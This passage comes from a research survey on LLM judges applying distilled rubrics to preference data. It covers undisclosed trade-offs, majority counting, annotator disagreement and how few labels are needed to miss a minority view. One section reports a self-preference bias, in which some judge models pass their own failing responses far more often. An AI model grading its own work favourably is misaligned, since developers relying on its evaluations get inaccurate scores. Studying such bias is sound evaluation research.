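Findeis and colleagues estimate that one run of their algorithm on 30 synthetic pairs with GPT-3.5-Turbo costs about $0.05, so cost is no obstacle to a test. Based on the arithmetic, net-correct ranking should drop brevity at a share of 40% and keep it at 60%, while selection by coding rate should depend much more on the embeddings than on the share.

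Another condition would test the limits of any selection rule. In it, everyone prefers detailed answers but clicks the wrong one 20% of the time. With single anonymous labels, these mistakes look the same as a committed minority of one in five, so a method that recovers a real minority will also report a false one here.

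## How far the judge model's own preferences fill the gaps

A language model still has to apply the criteria that survive every filter, and where they don't determine a verdict, the model's own preferences can. The nearly equal scores that judges reached with criteria from human and AI labels also hint that the judge contributes a lot.

### One list, two executors

Clifford and colleagues applied the same lists of 30 criteria in two ways, with an LLM judge and with a simple count of the criteria's votes. The two methods gave the same verdict on 73.4% of held-out pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

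So the judge departs from the count on about one pair in four. The accuracy figures give a rough idea of whose preferences it follows on those pairs. The judge matched 64.5% of the human labels and the count matched 60.7%. Whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them matches the label, so the judge alone matched it on 15.2% of all pairs and the count alone on 11.4%. The judge's departures therefore agreed with the annotators about 57% of the time, which means they carry some information about what people want, but not much.

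Some of these aren't departures, because the count defaults to the first response when the votes tie or no criterion applies. This probably happened often, since many criteria were very narrow. On AlpacaEval with the model DeepSeek v3.1, half of the 30 criteria applied to fewer than one training pair in 200. When no criterion covers a pair, the judge can rely only on its own preferences.

Clifford and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the refined criteria from ICAI+.

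| | Original criteria | Refined criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and count give the same verdict | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Judge matches the human label | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Count matches the human label | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Two models agree on whether a criterion applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Two models agree on which response it favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

Refining the criteria mostly helped the count, which became nearly as accurate as the judge. By the same calculation as before, when the judge still departed from the count, it matched the annotators only 52% of the time. A developer with good criteria can therefore replace the judge's hidden weighing with a rule that anyone can check, and lose about one point of accuracy. But refining did almost nothing to make different models interpret a criterion the same way.

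Some refined criteria include their own exceptions. One favours concrete specifics, "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Without this exception, the judge would choose between detail and brevity itself, and no one would see how it chose. But the exception applies only when the prompt asks for a short or simplified answer, so it doesn't help the fifth annotator in the ibuprofen example, who wants a short answer without asking for one.

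Accuracy is also a poor guide to what is on the list. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each wrote criteria and judged by them, and matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-out labels. DeepSeek's list dealt with relationships, empathy and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. Both lists may have captured the same underlying preferences in different words. It seems at least as likely that neither list affected the judgments much, especially since GPT-4o had matched AlpacaEval labels slightly better with no list.

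A list of criteria can override a judge model's own preferences, as the experiments with lemon ice cream and reversed labels showed. In those experiments, the criteria were explicit and applied to the pairs being judged, and little else on the list conflicted with them. Ordinary preferences about chatbot answers rarely meet these conditions, because most good qualities compete with some other good quality.

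### When criteria determine a winner

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a precise test for whether a rubric settles a comparison. Let $x_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ favours response A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of weightings that the rubric permits, each with weights that add up to 1. The rubric determines a winner only if every permitted weighting picks the same response:

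$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0 \ \ (\text{A wins}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k < 0 \ \ (\text{B wins})$$

Their example is the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A compares walking and the bus, including on cost. Response B briefly recommends one option. The criteria of naming two options and mentioning the cost favour A, while those of selecting one option and using at most 12 words favour B. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin. A rubric that permits both weightings therefore doesn't determine a winner, even though everyone agrees on the scores.

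Most distilled lists include no weights. If any positive weights are allowed, a response wins only when it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, which Pan and colleagues call the strict Pareto rule. In the earlier question about coffee and daily water, one criterion favoured the long reply and another the short one, so under this rule the guidance doesn't determine a winner. A judge that picks one anyway has added a trade-off of its own. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't disclose it.

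They built TradeoffBench to measure how often this happens. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger. A program checks each answer for correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word, so the right marks are known. In 1,345 pairs the criteria conflict. Often, in a simpler version of the ibuprofen disagreement, both answers are correct, but one includes the required supporting facts while the other keeps to the word limit.

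In the main test, six open-weight models (downloadable by anyone) received only which response each criterion favoured. The instructions were to answer "underdetermined" when the criteria favoured different responses, and they forbade weights, priorities and majority voting. With reasoning switched off in the models that offered it, none of the six made a mistake on the 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On the pairs with a conflict, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

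Most of these choices changed with the order of the responses, so they didn't reflect a stable preference. The six models named 2,233 winners between them, but only 577 of those choices stayed with the same response when the researchers swapped the labels A and B. All 577 went to the response that more criteria favoured, so the models were following the majority rule that the instructions had ruled out.

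Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in this setting. Three models with reasoning switched on judged every possible combination of marks, and broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. A developer who supplies the marks and states the rule can now expect a reasoning model to follow it. (A few lines of ordinary code would do the same job more cheaply.)

Distilled guidance usually supplies neither. Pan and colleagues therefore gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, in both orders. When the prompt included the strict rule, the model named no winner in any of the 400 cases. When the prompt left trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176, and in 119 of those (29.8% of the 400) it didn't state the trade-off it had made. The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, so a developer could probably lower this figure by asking for one.

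The pattern of winners is more troubling for minority views. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner 6% of the time when the criteria split evenly, 66% when they split two to one, and 96% when they split four to one. Whenever it named a winner in an uneven split, it chose the response that more criteria favoured. Ranking criteria by how many labels they match tends to fill the list with things the majority likes. If the judge then counts criteria, a single surviving rule about directness will lose to three rules that favour detail, however important the annotators thought directness was.

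On real chatbot answers, the judge almost always named a winner even when it reported that the criteria conflicted. Pan and colleagues tested it on 73 MultiPref pairs on which four people had all agreed which response was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. With trade-offs left open, GPT-6.1-sol reported a conflict between the three criteria 37 times, named a winner in 36 of those cases and explained its choice in 29.

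People also resolve such conflicts differently from one another. All the raters reported that the criteria conflicted in 23 of the 73 pairs, and in seven of those 23 they split over which response they preferred overall. In four of the seven, raters who had given identical scores on every criterion, including how strongly it favoured each response, still made opposite choices. None of the 50 pairs without a conflict divided the raters this way. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is hard to explain as carelessness. These raters wanted the same things but ranked them differently, so a list of what they wanted can't predict their choices, and whichever response the judge picks will go against some raters' preferences.

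### The same criterion, read differently

The judge also has to decide what "helpful" or "clear" means, and models differ on this too. When two models in the study by Clifford and colleagues both judged that a criterion applied, they chose different responses 28% of the time. A single model run twice chose different responses 19.5% of the time, so most of the disagreement would have appeared without any change of model. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time, about as often as a single model made the same choice twice. The lower average agreement across all the models comes mainly from the smaller ones. Better models may well come to interpret a criterion the same way, but not necessarily the way the annotators do.

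The annotators may not all have had the same reading. In MultiPref, each person scored both responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied the strict Pareto rule to each person's own scores, then replaced those scores with the average scores of the three other people who had judged the same pair. On the 2,707 judgments where the rule produced a winner with both sets of scores, it contradicted the person's overall preference 0.6% of the time using their own scores and 28.8% of the time using the other people's. Using the scores of just one other person did about as badly, so averaging didn't cause the difference.

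This looks like strong evidence that people apply a shared criterion differently, but the 0.6% figure probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Someone who has already decided that they like a response may score it as more helpful and more truthful to match. To the extent that this happens, the experiment only shows what was already known, that people disagree about which response is better. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that a written criterion conveys one person's preference to a judge. A judge that interpreted "helpful" exactly as three other annotators do on average would still get more than a quarter of these cases wrong for the fourth.

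A judge may also see no conflict where the raters saw one. On the 23 pairs where all four raters saw a conflict, the strict rule, which forbids trade-offs, should have stopped any judge from naming a winner. GPT-6.1-sol named one in 16 of 45 valid attempts, because its own scores put one response ahead with no drawback. Three open-weight reasoning models did this in more than half of their valid attempts. These models all followed the rule perfectly, given the scores they had assigned. Forbidding trade-offs therefore keeps a judge's preferences out of how it weighs a conflict, but not out of the scores that determine whether it sees one.

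These differences affect the models that judges help to train. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model on medical questions, using the same rubrics but a different judge for each copy. The rubrics were specific to each prompt, which should leave a judge less room for its own preferences than general guidance does. Even so, the trained copies' scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, up from 0.257 before training.

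The effect on length was much larger. On a sample of HealthBench prompts, 4% of the untrained model's answers reached 4,000 characters. After training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 16% did, and with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 97% did. Longer answers may satisfy more items on a rubric, so this doesn't necessarily mean that any judge prefers length itself. But the rubrics were identical, so the choice of judge accounts for the difference between the two judges' results, and for someone who wants a one-sentence answer, that choice matters more than most of the wording of the criteria.

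Judges can also have preferences that no annotator could share, such as a preference for their own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this using requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. When a response failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it anyway if they had written it. On HealthBench, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, though two Llama models judged their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models. The bias was much smaller when judges assessed one requirement at a time than when they chose between two responses, the task most distilled guidance is meant for.

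### Judges that agree with one another

If judges read a criterion differently, an obvious remedy is to clarify it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a way to do this without human labels. They broke rubrics into clauses, had five judges from three companies apply them, and asked a language model to rewrite the clauses the judges disagreed on most. As a control, the model also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

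On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The control edits had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which clauses the model rewrote. But agreement with the experts didn't detectably change (0.501 before and 0.494 after, on a different scale). On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

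Their explanation is that a procedure without human labels has no information about which reading the annotators had in mind. When the editor resolves an ambiguity, it may commit all five judges to a reading the experts never held. The editor and three of the judges were Claude models, which may have made the editor's wording easier for those judges to agree on.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, appear to contradict this. They had 13 language models and three human coders (themselves) classify texts from 14 political science studies. Clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement among the humans, and between the humans and the models. The results probably differ from Han and Kim's because the human coders here had used the clarified instructions, whereas Han and Kim compared judges using new wording with experts who had worked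 from the old wording.

People and judges can therefore converge if both follow the same clearer rule. That is the goal when classifying political texts, because the researcher decides what the categories mean. For preferences, a clearer rule only moves the disagreement to what the rule should be, because the fifth annotator will still want the short answer however clearly a developer defines "helpful". Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find the unclear clauses and asking people how to resolve them, which seems right.

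Liu, Harrington and colleagues use disagreement between judges differently, to filter out responses. Two judges rate each response the model produces in training. If their ratings differ by more than a set amount, the response receives the average reward of the other responses to that prompt, so it pushes the model in neither direction. With one pair of judges, this removed about 5% of responses on medical questions and raised the HealthBench score from 0.307 to 0.347. Their best combination, which also gave more weight to confident judges, reached 0.364. On science questions, the filter removed about 24% of responses, and the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

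If these are also the responses that people would contest, the filter keeps a judge from settling disputes it should not settle. Some evidence suggests they are. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the human coders, and they propose sending those texts to people for review.

But LLM judges don't always disagree about the texts that people disagree about. When Zhang and colleagues tested an LLM judge on MultiPref, it picked a winner as readily when annotators were split as when they agreed. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, as Li and colleagues found in a panel of 32. If both judges in a pair favor detail, they will both mark down the short ibuprofen answer, and the filter will keep it as a settled case. The filter removed 5% of medical responses, while annotators split on a far larger share of the pairs in MultiPref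 and HelpSteer2. Pairs and single responses aren't directly comparable, but the filter probably leaves most contested cases in.

So the filter catches disputes among annotators only when the judges also disagree. The disputes it misses are more worrying, because there the judges' shared preference replaces the annotators' divided ones. Liu, Harrington and colleagues also warn that the filter might exclude responses worth keeping, such as one in which one judge correctly spotted a safety problem that the other missed.

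More varied judges would help somewhat. A developer who picks judges by accuracy alone gets a panel whose preferences overlap more than necessary. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with less accurate but less similar ones. The panels' effective size, measured by how varied their errors were, rose by 25% to 56%, and their accuracy rose slightly.

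### Deferring, declaring or asking

The cleanest way to keep a judge's preferences out of a conflict is to not let it decide. Pan and colleagues worked out what would be lost by doing this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and then named an overall winner. They applied several rules to 30,425 comparisons, using people's scores instead of an LLM judge's.

| Rule | Comparisons decided | Decisions that contradict the person's choice | Same, among decisions the strict rule leaves open |
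|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: the winner is worse on no criterion | 78.0% | 0.9% | – |
| Every criterion has a weight between 20% and 40% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| All criteria have equal weight | 87.8% | 1.9% | 10.7% |

(The 10.7% follows from the counts they report: equal weights add 2,725 decisions on which the person had a preference, and 291 of them are wrong.)

The strict rule is almost always right but leaves more than a fifth of comparisons undecided. The middle rule partly specifies how the criteria trade off. Under it, three criteria beat one, because the three have 60% of the weight even in the worst case. Two criteria don't beat one when the fourth is neutral, because each side could have 40% of the weight. The middle rule decides only a few more comparisons than the strict rule. Equal weights decide many more, but with a higher error rate.

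That last row partly supports judges that count criteria. When more criteria favoured one response, people chose that response about 89% of the time, so counting is a decent guess about what a typical person wants. As with the MultiPref figure, though, people may have scored the criteria to suit their overall choice. The other 11% of choices could be spread across everyone or come from the same few people, and HUMAINE has no participant identifiers with which to check. If they come from the same few people, a rule that is right 89% of the time on average could be wrong nearly always for them.

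A first attempt to fill the gaps by asking people about their trade-offs went poorly. Pan and colleagues took up to four earlier choices from each of 80 MultiPref raters, all on pairs where the criteria conflicted, and used them to narrow down the weights that rater would accept for the criteria. This settled 110 more of 4,847 later judgments, and 15% of those with a clear preference came out wrong. Using up to eight choices did no better. One possible reason is that people's weights aren't fixed, and someone who wants a brief answer about painkillers may want a detailed one about a mortgage.

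Whether deferring is worthwhile depends on what happens to the undecided cases. A benchmark can report them as ties. A chatbot can ask the user which kind of answer they want, or give the short one and offer more. In training, an undecided pair doesn't change the model's behaviour in either direction, so its existing tendencies remain. If it already tends to give long answers, deferring doesn't help the fifth annotator, because that tendency then determines the length instead of the judge's preference.

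When two criteria conflict, it is usually better for the guidance to state which takes priority than to leave the choice to the judge. A line such as "if completeness and brevity conflict, prefer completeness" may serve the minority no better than the judge's own preference would, but the people whose preferences it overrides can read it and object. It also gives every judge the same instruction, which removes one source of variation between them. The developer still has to check the judge's scores on each criterion, because a judge that doesn't detect a conflict won't apply the line.

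Annotators are best placed to supply the missing trade-offs, and they needn't review every verdict. On HUMAINE, 8.3% of the verdicts that equal weights produce would not hold under the middle rule, and these contain 54% of the errors. A developer with a small budget for human judgment could spend it on these verdicts. The reviewers would need to include people who make the trade-off differently, since a single reviewer would only replace the judge's preference with their own.

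## How many labels it takes to notice a lost view

A developer can consult people who want short answers only after learning that they exist, and distilled guidance often starts from too few labels to show this. Xie and colleagues' procedure stopped after 70 preference pairs. That may be enough to learn the preferences most annotators share, but it reveals little about anyone else's.

### Seventy labels and one annotator in ten

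Suppose one annotator in ten prefers short answers and therefore disagrees with the rest on a fifth of the pairs. The developer collects 70 labels, each from a random person on a random pair. The chance that a given label records the minority's view on a contested pair is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The 70 labels contain 1.4 of these on average, and the chance that they contain none is

$$(1-0.02)^{70} \approx 0.24$$

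There is a further 35% chance of exactly one such label, which the developer could easily take for a mistake. The developer needs 149 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 455 for the same chance of seeing at least five.

Knowing who belongs to the minority doesn't help much, because a 10% group supplies only about 7 of the 70 labels. With $n$ labels, the usual 95% margin of error for a rate near one half is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$, which is 37 percentage points when $n$ is 7. If the guidance matched four of the group's seven labels, its true agreement with the group could be anywhere from about 20% to 94%. To reduce the margin to 10 points, the developer needs about 96 labels from the group, or 960 in all if it picks annotators at random.

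These figures assume that every label comes from a different person. If ten people label seven pairs each, there is a 35% chance that none of them belongs to the minority, and collecting more labels from the same ten people won't change that. The developer needs 29 people for a 95% chance of including at least one member of the minority, and 46 people for the same chance of including at least two, the fewest who could show that a taste is shared.

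Ivey and colleagues simulated a similar case to test NUTMEG, their method for separating shared disagreement from noise. They created 150 artificial annotators and 500 items, and gave a minority group a different view on a fifth of the items. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, NUTMEG recovered its views with 92% accuracy from five labels per item, compared with 80% for assuming that the minority always agrees with the majority. Reaching 92% for a 10% minority would have taken more than 15 labels per item, or over 7,500 in total. The main problem is that many items get no labels from the minority, since five random annotators include nobody from a 10% group about 59% of the time. Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend making sure that each group labels enough items, instead of simply collecting more labels.

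*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises related simulations from *Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues. With a fixed budget, adding items helped most for checking a model against the majority vote, while capturing the range of opinion called for more people per item, often more than ten. With the right balance of items and people, about 1,000 labels were enough for a repeatable comparison of two models. Seventy pairs with one label each is a much smaller budget, divided in the way best suited to finding the majority's view.

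Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) give a more optimistic estimate in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, that 20 annotators per item are enough to tell whether a group's views explain a polarised result. But their measure needs at least three annotators from the group. If the group makes up 10% of the annotator pool, a random sample of 20 includes that many only about a third of the time.

They also warn against pooling items to make up for a shortage of annotators. If women find one comment toxic and another harmless, while men think the reverse, the pooled ratings of men and women look the same. Likewise, a group that wants short answers about medicines and long ones about mortgages could appear to have no preference about length.

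### Two judges with 98% accuracy

In the example, guidance that always sides with the majority matches all of the majority's labels and 80% of the minority's. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 80% = 98%. A judge that applies the right criteria for each person but errs at random 2% of the time has the same overall accuracy.

| Accuracy on | Guidance that always sides with the majority | Right criteria for each person, 2% random errors |
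|---|---|---|
| All labels | 98% | 98% |
| The majority's labels | 100% | 98% |
| The minority's labels | 80% | 98% |
| All labels on contested pairs | 90% | 98% |
| The minority's labels on contested pairs | 0% | 98% |

The loss is even harder to detect with real judges. The short lists that Clifford and colleagues tested matched about 65% of held-out labels. At that level, a developer needs nearly 2,200 test labels to measure accuracy to within two points, the size of the entire loss in this example. Tests of LLM judges are often much smaller. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for testing a judge against human annotators, and found that its test statistic needed more items to stabilise where people agreed less.

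A developer who knows the groups can detect the loss by measuring accuracy for each one. Many developers would then focus on worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any group, because matching the majority's preferences better doesn't raise it. But with few labels, a group may score lowest just by chance. If guidance is 80% accurate for each of ten groups and each group supplies seven labels, there is an 80% chance that at least one group will have a measured accuracy of 57% or less.

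Comparing the judge with vote shares doesn't require dividing people into groups. In the example, the guidance implies a 100/0 split on contested pairs where people split 90/10, an error of 10 points. The error averages only 2 points over all pairs, so contested pairs should be reported separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly recommends separating unanimous pairs from split ones before interpreting a judge's errors. Separating them requires several votes per pair, and even with five votes, a pair on which the population splits 90/10 will look unanimous 59% of the time.

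Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that averages hid disagreement in real data. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each pair in MultiPref. In 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Both groups' labels still ranked the six chatbots in the same order, because the reversals largely cancelled out. Jha calculates that a ranking of ten chatbots would probably have changed.

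Some of the reversals would have happened even if experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes, since one in three random 2-to-2 splits puts the experts on one side and the crowdworkers on the other. But reversals that don't show up in the ranking can still affect any work that uses the labels pair by pair, as methods for extracting criteria do.

### What a rubric audit covers

PReMISE, the framework that Roy and colleagues use to extract and repair rubrics, also audits them on four axes:

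- Structural adequacy: three language models check each criterion's wording, including whether it measures a single behaviour and gives concrete conditions for high and low scores.
- Reliability: the audit measures whether different judge models agree, whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether scores stay the same when someone paraphrases the criterion.
- Preference fit: the audit measures how many criteria apply to a typical prompt, whether they suit their own dataset better than others, how many independent directions they cover, and how well a judge using them predicts held-out labels.
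- Adversarial robustness: one model writes responses meant to score highly while violating a criterion's intent, and another checks whether they really violate it.

None of the four axes measures accuracy by group, accuracy on contested pairs or the match to vote shares. Preference fit comes closest, but it uses only one label per pair. The number of independent directions depends on how the criteria's scores vary across prompts, not on how many kinds of people the criteria serve. Reliability measures agreement among judge models. The three criteria left in the health example could score well on all four axes even with no rule about length.

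The audit shows the danger of relying on a single measure. Six methods each led on at least one measure, but none led on all of them. Rubrics from the method of Xie and colleagues had the highest average accuracy, 68.7%, but only 3% of their criteria applied to a typical UltraFeedback prompt.

Accuracy by group would be easy to add for datasets that record who voted. Roy and colleagues test each rubric on 3,000 held-out pairs. A group that cast 10% of the votes would supply about 300 of those labels, enough to measure a rubric's accuracy for that group to within six points.

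### Better use of the same budget

A developer who knows where to look can detect a minority view with seventy labels. For each way of collecting labels, the table shows how many would record the minority's view on contested pairs.

| How the developer collects 70 labels | Average number of such labels | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Random people, random pairs | 1.4 | 24% |
| Half from the minority, random pairs | 7 | 0.04% |
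| Random people, contested pairs only | 7 | 0.06% |
| Half from the minority, contested pairs only | 35 | 0% |

Oversampling the minority makes estimates of what the whole population wants less precise. The developer has to weight each minority label by 0.2 and each majority label by 1.8, which makes the 70 labels about as informative as 43 random ones. Recruitment is also expensive, because finding 35 members of a 10% group means screening about 350 people, and a demographic questionnaire won't identify people who like short answers.

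Contested pairs are hard to find too. If people split 90/10 on a pair, two random annotators will disagree about it only 18% of the time. The developer could instead pick pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, which takes almost no effort but only tests for a disagreement the developer already suspects. The developer also can't use a sample of divisive pairs to estimate how often a criterion applies to ordinary questions.

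The label format also matters. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), a study of anti-autistic language, annotators took twice as long to compare two sentences as to rate sentences on a scale, and they agreed least when comparing. Rating chatbot answers may not save as much time, but ratings can record that both answers were good.

Chua and colleagues asked participants to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, which allows eight possible answers per prompt, compared with three when people pick a winner. Each person had to make three judgments and give a written reason for each. Acceptability labels alone can still miss preferences. The fifth annotator in the ibuprofen example might accept both answers but always prefer the short one.

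More annotators can't make up for a rubric that leaves something out. *JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that as more people score responses with a rubric, the average converges on the scores the rubric leads people to give, and those scores may not rank the responses correctly.

### From ratings to trained models

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether trained models are affected by who rates the training data and how disagreements between raters are handled. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Each response had about three raters, who disagreed 85% of the time. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven models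 on each version.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings for 1,761 responses, whereas requiring full agreement left only about 15% of the responses. But the amount of data can't explain the whole pattern, because averaging leaves only one rating per response and did almost as well as keeping them all. Detail in the ratings also helped, since reducing the five-point scale to "agree" or "disagree" shrank the best result to −0.198, though this also dropped the neutral ratings.

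The mix of annotators had a smaller effect than how their ratings were combined. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Keeping every rating instead of taking the majority made a difference of 0.084.

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive approaches make models safer. Their results show that discarding disagreement changes a model, but they don't establish that keeping it serves minorities, because the majority may also have wanted less toxic responses.

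The scores also came from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. It scored models trained on White participants' ratings 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings. But Black participants had given the original responses higher ratings for emotional awareness than White participants had, so the two groups may have different standards, and GPT-4o-mini's may be closer to one group's. The researchers would have needed to ask Black users which models served them better.

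### Asking people why

A written reason can explain why an annotator preferred a response when the label doesn't make that clear. *Beyond Preferences* gives the example of a user who told a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses asked what this meant. The annotator preferred the longer one and found the shorter one dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the problem in English. From the label alone, a discoverer might infer that the annotator liked detail.

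The method in *Beyond Preferences*, called Grounded Constitutional AI, takes half its principles from annotators' reasons for their choices in HelpSteer2 and half from statements about how AI should behave that PRISM participants wrote before using the chatbots. A language model turns each reason or statement into general principles, and the method then groups similar principles and condenses each group. It ranks the principles drawn from reasons by how well they predict the labels. For the principles drawn from statements, it favours groups whose members closely resemble one another, as a rough sign of consensus.

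The researchers compared ten principles produced this way with ten from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of 51 people shown both lists, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But when another 50 people each rated six single principles without seeing the full lists, the two sets didn't differ significantly in personal agreement, suitability for governing AI or six of seven other qualities. The principles from Inverse Constitutional AI scored higher on the seventh, fairness (4.33 against 4.08 out of 5).

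The lists suggest an explanation. Several of the older method's principles call for detail, elaboration or clear structure, and few people would object to any one of them. The new list also covers false information, harm and impartiality. The older list omits these topics, but readers could notice that only by seeing the whole list.

Inverse Constitutional AI received no statements from PRISM, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of asking for reasons. Fairness came up in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, so the PRISM statements may account for much of the result.

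Reasons also don't protect a rare view from the selection step. The program divides a principle's correct predictions by the number of relevant pairs plus nine. A principle that is right on all six of its relevant pairs scores 40%, while one that is right on 60 out of 100 scores 55%. Writing reasons also takes annotators time, and the language model that condenses the reasons can introduce its own preferences.

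*Beyond Preferences* treats its constitutions as candidates for the people affected to discuss and ratify, but gives no procedure for this. A developer could start by showing people the whole list and asking what is missing. Twenty-nine random people would probably include someone from a group that makes up 10% of the population, and that person could describe the missing view in a sentence instead of revealing it through dozens of choices. They would still have to notice the gap, which a rule about concise wording could hide.
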